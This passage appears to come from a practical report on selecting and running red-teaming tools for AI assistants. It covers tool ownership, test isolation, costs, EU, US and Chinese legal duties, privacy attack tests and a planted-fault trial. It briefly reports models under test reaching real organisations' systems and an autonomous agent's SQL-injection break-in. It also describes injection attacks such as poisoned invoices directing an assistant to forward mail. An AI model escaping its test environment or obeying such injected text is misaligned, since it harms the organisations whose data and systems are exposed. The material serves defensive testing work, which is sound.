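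The company should therefore pin the scanner and all its dependencies, verify their checksums, and wait a few days before adopting a routine release. But a pinned version keeps its known flaws until someone updates it. The company should also check that someone still maintains the tool. Agent Security Index found in November 2026 that promptmap, a small injection scanner, had received no changes since December 2025.

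Pinning won't stop every such attack, so the machine that runs the scanner should hold as few keys and as little data as possible. The keys should work only for testing, expire soon, have a low spending limit and give no access to production systems, to limit what an attacker can do with them if they are stolen.

### Who owns the tools

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. A company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of OpenAI's competitors may therefore be using an OpenAI product to do so.

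*Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, from the investment research site Sacra, predicts that companies with models from several suppliers may see Promptfoo as biased and look for a neutral tool. A company that tests an OpenAI rival's model in Promptfoo's default mode sends the attacks and answers, in effect a list of that model's weaknesses, to a service that OpenAI owns.

On the day of the announcement, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, responded to the first worry by promising in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool will stay open source and keep supporting many providers' models. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI pledged to keep the current MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. If OpenAI made the local grading rules favour its own models, outsiders could see the change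 and publish a version without it.

This is a good answer for the code that runs on the user's machine, but not for the hosted service, where users can't check how the attacks are written. An outside group that copied the code would also lose the remote-only tests unless it built replacements. Nothing in these announcements suggests that Promptfoo's results favour OpenAI. A buyer can check for this by running the same saved attacks on two suppliers' models and having an evaluator from a third company grade the stored answers.

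Security vendors have been buying testing firms too. Agent Security Index lists Zscaler as the owner of SPLX, and in November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, whose attack agent was discussed earlier, though the deal had not closed by November 9. Their conflict of interest differs from that of a model developer, which gains when its own model passes. A vendor that sells protection as well as testing gains when a scan raises many alarms. Some independent firms have the same conflict. Gray Swan, for example, sells both continuous testing and a product that protects a running system. For the company assistant, access to the raw answers matters more than who owns the testing tool, because the company can then have someone else grade them.

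### Isolation, spending limits and permission

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' systems through misconfigured evaluations. If a test environment is connected to the outside world, an agent that can use tools may be able to reach real systems without breaking out of it.

A company can make a smaller version of the same mistake by testing with a real mail server and a made-up address. If the tester's poisoned invoice orders the assistant to forward ten messages to that address, and the address turns out to belong to somebody, a successful attack sends that person the company's mail. The tester should use an address that the company controls and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them.

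An agent test therefore needs its own copies of the mailbox, the staff directory and the ticket system, with separate credentials. The network should block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of addresses, such as the model's host. Before the first attack, the tester should try to reach a blocked address from inside the environment and confirm that the connection fails. Someone must also be able to stop the test immediately whenever it is running, even at night.

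Automated attacks can become expensive quickly. Promptfoo writes five tests by default for each type of attack in each language, so 40 types in five languages make 1,000 attacks. If an adaptive strategy makes up to 50 tries at each attack, and each try takes the agent ten model calls, the scan could make 500,000 calls. At the 0.6 cents per answer calculated earlier, that is $3,000 for the target alone. Promptfoo records how many requests and tokens it used to write the attacks, but this doesn't stop a run that has gone wrong. The company should set a hard spending limit on the account that pays for the calls. If a scan reaches that limit, the company should mark the remaining tests as not run.

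The company can authorise attacks on its own assistant, but it may not own every system the assistant uses. OpenAI tells customers of its managed red-teaming service to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test. They may not use the service to look for vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. Whichever tool the company uses, it needs permission to test systems it doesn't own. If the assistant checks payslips through an outside payroll firm's system, the company needs to either get that firm's consent before sending attacks there or replace the system with an imitation.

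A scan may involve up to three model providers, one each for the target, the model that writes attacks and the evaluator, and all of them see text that looks like abuse. Promptfoo warns that some providers, "such as Anthropic", may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases, and recommends its default, an OpenAI model. This advice may be sound and may well predate OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, but it also sends business to OpenAI. The company should read each provider's current rules on automated attacks and ask for written permission where they are unclear. It should also test from a separate account, because if a provider suspended the account behind the live assistant, the whole staff would lose access to it.

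The written authorisation should name the systems and accounts in scope, the dates, the permitted attacks, the spending limit, the outside services that may receive data, and the person who can stop the test. Someone with authority over those systems should sign it before the first run. If the company hires an outside tester, the authorisation should also specify who keeps the logs and when the tester must delete its copies.

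## What laws and standards require a test to show

A signed authorisation and a full set of logs show that the company tested its assistant carefully, but whether they satisfy a regulator depends on what the rule requires. A rule may require an organisation to carry out tests, to keep a record and sometimes hand it over, or to make the system secure, robust or anonymous to some degree, however it tests.

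If a scan finds that poisoned invoices hijack the company assistant in 8% of tries, and the company files the log and changes nothing, it has met any duty to test and document. But it may have broken a duty to reach a result, and the log is evidence that the company knew about the weakness. A company with a well-protected assistant but no records can't show that the assistant is secure.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

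Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. These are products that other EU laws already regulate (such as medical devices), the safety components of those products, and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The article probably doesn't cover a company assistant that answers questions about leave, but it probably would if managers started using the assistant to rank staff for promotion.

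An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mainly imposes a duty to reach a result. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the article's wording. Robustness concerns accidental errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attempts by outsiders to alter what the system does, so jailbreaks fit better under cybersecurity. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning. The list is open-ended and doesn't mention prompt injection.

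A system can meet the Act's "appropriate" level and still be vulnerable to some attacks. Nolte and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every attack, and that the Act's rules on risk management accept some remaining risk. An attack success rate above zero therefore doesn't prove that a system breaches the Act. The required level also depends on the system's purpose and on the state of the art, so it can rise while the system stays the same. Resisting every prompt on an old list therefore doesn't prove compliance, especially now that researchers have published much stronger adaptive attacks.

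Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, before the system goes on the market or into service. A release gate like the one described earlier fits this well if the company sets the limit before it sees the results. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, so a provider could choose the more favorable one afterwards. The provider's documentation must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and the provider must keep it for ten years.

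Article 15 applies to the whole system, so a prompt scanner covers only part of what it requires. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. They also suggest identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities by asking whether each one would disappear if the model were replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the stranger's e-mail would not have affected such a program, so the vulnerability that let the e-mail instruct Copilot was specific to AI. The Teams service that fetched any address would still have been vulnerable, so that flaw was not specific to AI.

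Article 15 binds the provider, meaning whoever develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds its own assistant around a downloaded model is therefore a provider of that assistant. Deployers, who use a system that someone else provides, must mainly follow its instructions for use. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes deployers in the article's scope, which is broader than the law's wording. Its list of records to keep is useful, but completing it doesn't establish compliance.

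Harmonised standards are meant to make "appropriate" more precise. If a provider follows one that is listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed that date. A buyer should ask any vendor who claims conformity for the standard's number and its entry in the Journal.

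### Developers of the largest models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 doesn't apply to the company in the example. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning on help-desk tickets takes a tiny fraction of that.

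Developers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. They must also achieve an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues found that several language versions, including the French and German, use the same word for "adequate" here and "appropriate" in Article 15, which suggests that the standard is the same. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have no equivalent duty. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists only technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content for them.

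These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the code would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. It is still useful to anyone buying a scanner, because it describes good test evidence in more detail than the Act does.

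A developer that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results. The report must describe how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each. Random choice prevents the developer from picking flattering examples, and the samples let the AI Office check the scoring. But five samples are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. If 3% of the answers are failures, five random answers have an 86% chance of including none. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the developer can supply them only if its testing tool stored the raw answers.

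The code also requires rigorous evaluations. Its examples of good practice include using large enough samples, rerunning tests under different conditions, keeping test data out of training, reading full transcripts carefully and checking human labelling. The developer should record how the test environment differs from real use. A scanner that prints one percentage without repeat runs, versions or transcripts can't show that the developer did any of this.

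Weak attacks don't count as good evidence either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that testing must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, which may mean allowing more computation, lifting rate limits, adding tools or fine-tuning the model. The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what they should have access to, including the model's internal activations, its gradients and the version with the fewest safety measures. A scanner with only black-box access can't do most of the testing that this deeper access allows.

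The company can't use its supplier's report as evidence about its own assistant. The code concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A model could pass the evaluations for all four and still forward ten messages to a stranger.

### Data protection and anonymous models

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the company assistant. It binds the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and in part the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and a process for regularly testing whether the security measures work. Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health records. A scan provides evidence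 for that assessment but can't replace it, because the assessment must also explain why the use of the data is necessary and proportionate.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to call its model anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tells its members, the EU's data protection authorities, how to judge such a claim. They must decide case by case, because personal data can remain in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

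A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. "Anyone else" includes people who were never meant to have the model.

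In slides for a webinar with the EU's cybersecurity agency, the EDPB (2025) lists attacks that a controller should test against: attribute inference, membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction. Regurgitation is when a model outputs its training text. Model inversion and reconstruction use the model to recover records it was trained on. The EDPB's opinion describes its list of evidence as neither exhaustive nor conclusive, so completing every test doesn't guarantee that an authority will agree with the controller.

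### A hospital that calls its model anonymous

Suppose a hospital uses software to remove the names from the discharge letters of 40,000 patients, then fine-tunes an open-weight model on the letters to draft new ones. The hospital declares the model anonymous and wants to share it with other hospitals without treating the weights as patient data.

Even with names removed, a rare disease in a small village can still identify someone. The planned release determines who could attack the model. The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, but the assessment should always consider direct access to the model. Tests through a chat page with an output filter would therefore be poor evidence.

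The hospital needs white-box tests and a group of patients whose letters it left out of training.

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of real letters from their openings | Even the most exposed letter is very unlikely to appear in as many samples as an attacker could afford | Details that identify a patient appear |
| Canaries (planted fake details) | Exposure at the level of chance, for every number of repetitions found in the real letters | Exposure clearly above chance |
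| Attribute inference, such as guessing a known patient's diagnosis | Equal success on patients in the training data and patients left out | Clearly more success on patients in the training data |
| Membership inference | Nobody stands out, even among the highest scores | Some patients stand out, even if the average looks like guessing |

The comparison with left-out patients helps distinguish memorization from medical knowledge. If the model guesses the right diagnosis for 31% of left-out patients and 32% of patients in the training data, it is probably reasoning from age and symptoms. If the second figure is 45%, it has learned something about the people in the letters. An extraction test that checks only for exact wording could miss that leak.

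An average can also hide the patients at risk, and the EDPB's test applies to each of them. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 patients whose records were used in training and 1,000 whose records were not. The attack scores 30 of the first group above everyone in the second and can't separate the rest. The AUC is then 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But if the attack were guessing, the top 30 places would all go to patients from the training data less than once in a billion tests. As with the psychiatric register mentioned earlier, membership in the training data can by itself reveal an illness.

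Sample size also limits the claim. If the hospital plants 300 canaries and recovers none, the true recoverable share may still be as high as 1%. If real letters leaked at that rate, 400 patients would be affected. The hospital could strengthen its case with differential privacy, a training method that adds calculated noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The limit should cover all of a patient's letters together. The hospital could then cite a mathematical bound as well as failed attacks.

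Even if tests recover no patient data, the weights may still contain personal details from web pages in the original developer's training data. The hospital can test for its own letters, but it has no list of the people in the original data. It could reasonably claim that its fine-tuning added no recoverable patient data, but it probably can't get the evidence needed to call the whole model anonymous.

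A report labelled "AI Act compliant" wouldn't show that the hospital's model is anonymous. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of protection for a system and allows some remaining risk, whereas anonymity requires that the likelihood of extracting any person's data be insignificant, even for someone with direct access to the weights. The label would also be premature, because the Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply, and a tool that drafts letters may never count as high-risk. Article 15 covers confidentiality attacks, so some tests could help show both compliance and anonymity, but the hospital would need their raw results.

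If the claim fails, the hospital can still use the model, but it has to treat the weights as personal data and justify sharing them. *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the opinion does not cover impact assessments or special categories of data, which include health data. The hospital must therefore meet the GDPR's rules on both separately. Even if the claim succeeds, the notes that doctors type into the model remain personal data, so the GDPR still applies to them.

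### The United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) suggests red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, defending with AI and resisting attacks that use AI. Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate.

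Voluntary guidance can still have legal effect. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through red teaming. A customer can also write NIST's profile into a contract.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law mainly requires documentation and does not require an independent audit, but a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests advanced models,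 has published a template for such frameworks that draws on both the EU code and the California law.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law applies to a company merely because it deploys one of these developers' models.

The Illinois Human Rights Act applies to deployers. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect. The Act doesn't prescribe a test, but a security scan wouldn't show compliance. The employer would have to compare the assistant's answers for people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

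### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets numerical targets. It covers generative AI services for the public in mainland China, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that only a company's own staff can use. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but authorities use its requirements when they review services, so providers have good reason to treat it as compulsory.

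The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks in the standard, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 more questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In random samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

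The limit on needless refusals is a good idea, and the standard is easy to check. But a fixed bank of questions doesn't test resistance to adaptive attacks. A model can also pass by chance. One whose true refusal rate is 93% would reach 95% in about one in ten samples of 300 questions. A tool used for this standard should record how it drew the sample and whether anyone drew another sample after the model failed.

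### The ETSI baseline, and rules for health and finance

ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a baseline for the security of AI models and systems. It grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Under the baseline, developers should test a model or system before they release it, and the organisations that operate it should test it before they deploy it. HackerOne's *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* highlights the UK code's call for independent testers, though HackerOne sells such testing.

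The baseline suits the company assistant better than the EU's code for large models does, because the baseline applies to ordinary systems and gives the operator its own duty to test. The baseline binds only organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract. Meeting it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Official Journal lists it for that purpose.

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule applies to healthcare providers that use electronic billing, health insurers, and contractors that handle patient data for them. They must analyse risks to electronic patient data, re-evaluate their security periodically and when their systems change, and keep the required documentation for six years. A hospital that connects an assistant to patient records has changed its systems, so it must re-evaluate its security, even though the rule doesn't mention language models.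 If the scanner sends the assistant's answers to a hosted evaluator, the host may also be handling patient data, in which case the hospital needs a suitable contract with it before the scan.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. At least once a year, they must test every system that supports a critical or important function, with exceptions for the smallest firms. A bank's assistant that prepares payments may support such a function, but one that only looks up holiday rules probably doesn't. The testers must be independent but can be employees. Authorities also select some firms for simulated attacks on live systems, normally every three years.

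### Tests that are illegal to run

Some harmful outputs are illegal to create even for a test. The clearest case is sexual images of children, which are a crime to produce or possess in many countries, whatever the tester intended. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a law that would let authorised bodies test whether models can produce such images. A company shouldn't assume it has similar permission, and its own managers can't grant it.

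Testers can often use a substitute, such as checking whether a filter blocks the request before it reaches the image generator, or measuring a related ability that is lawful to test. The EU code allows such proxy evaluations when the real material is classified. A scanner should let the buyer switch off any category of test before the run and mark that category as "not tested" in the results.

### From rule to record

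No single report satisfies all these rules, but one well-kept log can provide the information needed for most of them. In the table, "result", "test" and "document" refer to the three duties.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Duty | Record the tool must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Result, test and document | Metrics and thresholds set before the run, the full log, and a report that someone can date and sign |
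| AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test and document; result for cybersecurity | The protocol, attacks, model version, scores and fixes |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Test and document | Random samples of raw inputs and outputs, repeats, scoring method and attack settings |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors | Result and test | Dated scans at regular intervals, with retests after each fix |
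| GDPR, Article 35 | Controllers | Document | Risks to people before and after each protective measure |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Controllers that claim a model is anonymous | Result | White-box results for each type of privacy attack, including the most exposed people |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Nobody by itself | Voluntary | Results for each type of attack, linked to the profile's suggested actions |
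| California's frontier AI law | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Document | Summaries of risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Document | The same summaries, and times and logs for incident reports |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employers | Result | Answers to matched requests that differ only in a protected characteristic |
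| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Public generative AI services | Result and test | The question bank's version, the random samples, pass rates and both refusal rates |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators that adopt it | Test | Separate results from before release and before deployment |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Result, test and document | The risks found, the system change that prompted the test, and every outside service that received data |
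| DORA | EU financial firms | Test and document | Yearly results for each critical system, the tester's independence, and proof of repairs |

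## Matching a tool to a system

A tool suits a system if it can carry out the attacks the organisation is worried about, through the entry points a real attacker would use, and detect the harm when they succeed. It must also do this without sending data anywhere the organisation may not send it. A scanner can keep every record a regulator asks for and still be a poor choice, because it may never send the attacks that a particular system will face. For example, a tool that sends thousands of jailbreaks through the company assistant's chat window but can't put an invoice containing malicious instructions in its mailbox is unsuitable for testing the invoice attack, however well it performs on other systems.

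### The threat model built into a tool

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with the example of a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault gives the team personnel files. Lockpicks wouldn't help the con artist and might make the employee suspicious. By choosing the tools, the bank decides before the test begins which weaknesses the team can find.

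A threat model describes a system, the people who interact with it, what can go wrong and who is harmed. CSET argues that every testing tool has a built-in threat model, set by the formats it supports, the data it comes with, its automation and its interface. For example, one tool might test an office assistant that can read and send e-mail by hiding instructions in messages to make it send out confidential data. The results would be poor evidence about whether the same assistant could destroy the company's systems while working for an honest user, because both the people involved and the harm are different.

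CSET examined 23 tools, of which 18 could run tests on a target and 5 only helped testers, for example by writing prompts. The tools range from benchmarks, which run a fixed set of prompts and need little setup, to harnesses, which provide the software for running a test but leave the data and much of the code to the tester. CSET gives garak as an example of a benchmark and Inspect as an example of a harness. Both have since become harder to classify, because garak can now write some of its attacks and Inspect has ready-made evaluations. But a team without programmers can still test only for the threats that a tool's developers thought of.

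More than half of the tools used a language model to judge answers, and CSET found none with explicit support for human scoring during a run. A company that wants its own staff to label answers will probably need to export the logs and label them elsewhere.

### OWASP's criteria for buyers

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (4 February 2026) is for organisations choosing a testing firm or an automated tool. It divides systems into simple ones, which only produce text, and advanced ones, which take actions. The advanced group includes systems built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes the criteria in detail.

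| System | What the vendor should be able to test | Measures to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Conversations over many turns, attackers who pose as someone else, repeated attempts | Rates of successful jailbreaks and filter bypasses, frequency of false answers, severity of leaks |
| Simple, with retrieval | The same, plus attacks on the search component and the passages it finds | How reliable retrieval stays under attack |
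| Advanced | Manipulated tool calls, planted memories, messages between agents, ordinary users who get the agent to call an administrator's tools | Rates of unsafe and mistaken tool calls, and of contamination between agents |

A good vendor, by these criteria, runs reproducible multi-turn tests, finds faults specific to the customer's system, and has a person verify every serious finding. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and severity scores that nobody can recalculate. If the system takes actions, another warning sign is a vendor that examines only the model's answers. A buyer can check for stock jailbreaks at little expense by running garak on the same target first and asking the vendor what it found beyond garak's results.

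As Help Net Security reports, a vendor should be able to say how long it keeps prompts and answers, how it isolates sensitive ones, who can read them and whether it sends them to outside model providers.

The division into simple and advanced systems is the weakest part of the buying criteria. usd, a German firm that sells penetration tests, objects in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data, connect to internal interfaces or trigger real operations. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* has a better scheme, which classifies each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. A hospital model that only writes text would count as simple under the buying criteria, but its data alone would make it high-risk under this scheme.

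usd also complains that the criteria rely too much on automated tools and neglect the web pages, permissions and servers around the model. It sells manual tests of whole systems, so it would profit if buyers agreed. But the second complaint has good support. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026), from a consulting firm, cites a break-in at McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026, in which an autonomous agent used a simple SQL injection and exposed 46.5 million chat messages in under two hours. A tool that tests only how a model responds to prompts would not have found that flaw.

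OWASP credits the criteria to its GenAI Security Project, a community of more than 25,000 members that is partly funded by companies selling AI security products. In March, OWASP (2026) listed NeuralTrust, Straiker, F5 and Fujitsu among its new sponsors. Fujitsu, whose researchers ran the evaluator studies described earlier, is developing its own scanner. Most of the criteria make a vendor's work harder, so this funding doesn't discredit them, but such sponsors have little reason to warn buyers away from automated platforms.

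### The manual and the product survey

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, explains how to run a test, whereas the buying criteria cover choosing a provider or tool. Its eight phases run from planning and reconnaissance, through attacks and impact assessment, to reporting and repair. NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described the draft that was open for comment in July. In that draft, every confirmed exploit becomes a regression test, and the measures include attack success rate, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds), recall and false-positive rate. An ordinary scan can't measure recall because nobody knows how many faults it missed. To measure it, a buyer has to plant faults and count how many the tool finds.

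OWASP also surveys the market. Its *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026), published on 9 April, was its first survey devoted to red teaming, according to Modalavalasa's *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update* (2026). Modalavalasa, who contributes to the OWASP project and works for the vendor Straiker, notes that Straiker appears in all three of that quarter's surveys. Lasso Security, another vendor, reports that the survey also describes attack scenarios for agents, such as malicious instructions in tool responses and one customer's data reaching another. These scenarios can help a buyer list entry points.

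The online directory, OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, lists 39 products under red teaming, and 238 commercial and 40 open-source products across all categories. OWASP states that the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement, and many entries read like advertisements (for example, "the industry's fastest guardrails"). The directory also lists CalypsoAI under its own name, although F5 has bought it, according to OWASP's March announcement. A buyer can use the directory to make a first list of candidates, but inclusion is not evidence of quality.

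### From a long list to a trial

The quickest checks should come first, because a trial takes weeks of staff time, while checking a tool against data rules can exclude it in an afternoon.

1. Exclude every tool that would break a data or legal rule. The rule should name the data, since a ban on sending help-desk tickets outside the company excludes a cloud platform for tests on real tickets but not for tests on invented ones. The tool must also run where the testing has to happen. In Walton (2026), in *LLMHaxor Update*, a penetration tester at the firm TrustedSec describes clients who require all tests to run from a machine they provide, sometimes without internet access. Larger tools often can't be installed there. Walton still uses a small tool of his own, which runs from a user's home directory with a local model and needs no special permissions.

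2. List the entry points the tests must reach and where the harm would appear. For the company assistant, the list pairs supplier invoices with the outbox, and the chat window with the answers. Ordinary security tools will cover part of the list, and GSA's *Application Security Testing Buyers Guide* (2023), from the US government's purchasing agency, sorts those by type. OWASP recommends deciding the minimum coverage in advance and reporting every untested threat as a finding. The vendor should then demonstrate a connection to the real application. Walton warns that a badly formatted message can leave testers attacking a different layer from the one they intended. He also had to extend his tool when chat pages moved to WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open for messages in both directions.

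3. Set the requirements for evaluators and repeats. The company decides which failures matter if they happen even once and which matter only above a certain rate. It then works out the number of tries for each, and rejects tools that can't make that many or that don't keep the raw answers.

4. Hold a trial with planted faults. Two or three tools should be left by this point. Each gets the same test copy of the system, the same number of tries and the same time for setup.

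### A trial with 40 planted faults

The company builds a test copy of its assistant and plants 40 faults in it. These include a salary file that every employee can search, a password in the system prompt, a disabled output filter and a system prompt instruction to obey any document marked "urgent". The company also picks 60 acceptable behaviours that a tool might wrongly flag, such as quoting the published salary bands or summarising a harmless invoice that mentions forwarding.

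A tester confirms by hand that each fault works, and the vendors don't see the list of faults. Forty wordings that reveal the same password count as one fault. Faults that might hide each other go into separate copies of the assistant. The tools also need enough tries, since five tries have only a 41% chance of revealing a fault that appears in 10% of answers.

Suppose that one tool finds 30 of the 40 faults and raises false alarms on 6 of the 60 sound behaviours. It has found 75% of the faults, and 30 of its 36 alarms are correct, which is 83%. With only 40 faults, the 75% is imprecise. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives its 95% interval:

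$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.75$, $n=40$ and $z=1.96$, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Even this is somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the 40 faults as a random sample of all the faults the assistant might have, when they are the ones the company's staff happened to think of.

The 83% will not hold in normal use, where faults are much rarer than in the trial. If 50 of 1,000 behaviours were faulty, the tool would find about 38 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate of 10% is better for planning, although its interval runs from about 5% to 20%.

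A rival tool finds 33 of the same 40 faults, or 83%. Because the faults are the same, the comparison depends only on those that one tool finds and the other misses. Suppose that both find 28, the first tool alone finds 2 and the rival alone finds 5. If the tools were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that found each of those seven faults, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would occur by chance 45% of the time.

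At best, the rival tool found all 30 of the first tool's faults and 3 more. Two equally good tools would still produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time by chance. The rival would have to find all 30 and 6 more for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of this size, the company would need about 240 planted faults, if the tools disagreed on the same share of them.

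Few companies will plant 240 faults, so a company should usually choose based on which faults each tool missed rather than on the totals. If only the first tool found the poisoned invoice, and the other tool's five extra finds were all rude poems, the first tool is the better one for this assistant.

### A shop assistant on a hosted model

An online shop's assistant answers customers' questions from product pages, delivery terms and the returns policy, all public. It runs on a rented model and can't look up orders. The shop's main risks are false promises, offensive answers that a customer could publish, and people who run up its bill.

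A customer might persuade the shop's assistant to confirm a 40-day return window when the policy allows only 30 days. A standard list of jailbreaks is unlikely to include that, so the shop needs a tool in which it can write its own rules, such as Promptfoo or Giskard, plus an occasional broad scan with garak. Because its documents are public, the shop can use hosted models to write the attacks and evaluate the results, and these are usually better than local ones. Real customer transcripts contain names and addresses, so they should stay out of the tests.

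The conventional part consists of a dynamic test of the chat page, a dependency scan, a load test for missing quotas and a search of the system prompt for passwords. The shop can rule out gradient-based attacks, model-file scanners and privacy auditors, because it has neither the weights nor any training data of its own. It doesn't need an agent benchmark either. If the assistant also reads customer reviews, outsiders can add text to the documents it reads, so the tests must include injected text.

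The shop should run a fixed suite after every change to the prompt or documents, and at least once a week because the host can change the model without notice. At the price calculated earlier, 1,000 answers a week would cost about $300 a year. An adaptive attack over several turns is worth running before launch, after each model change and perhaps every quarter. The person who handles returns should write the rules and read a sample of answers. The shop probably doesn't need a specialist tester until the assistant can see orders or issue refunds.

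### A hospital model fine-tuned on patient notes

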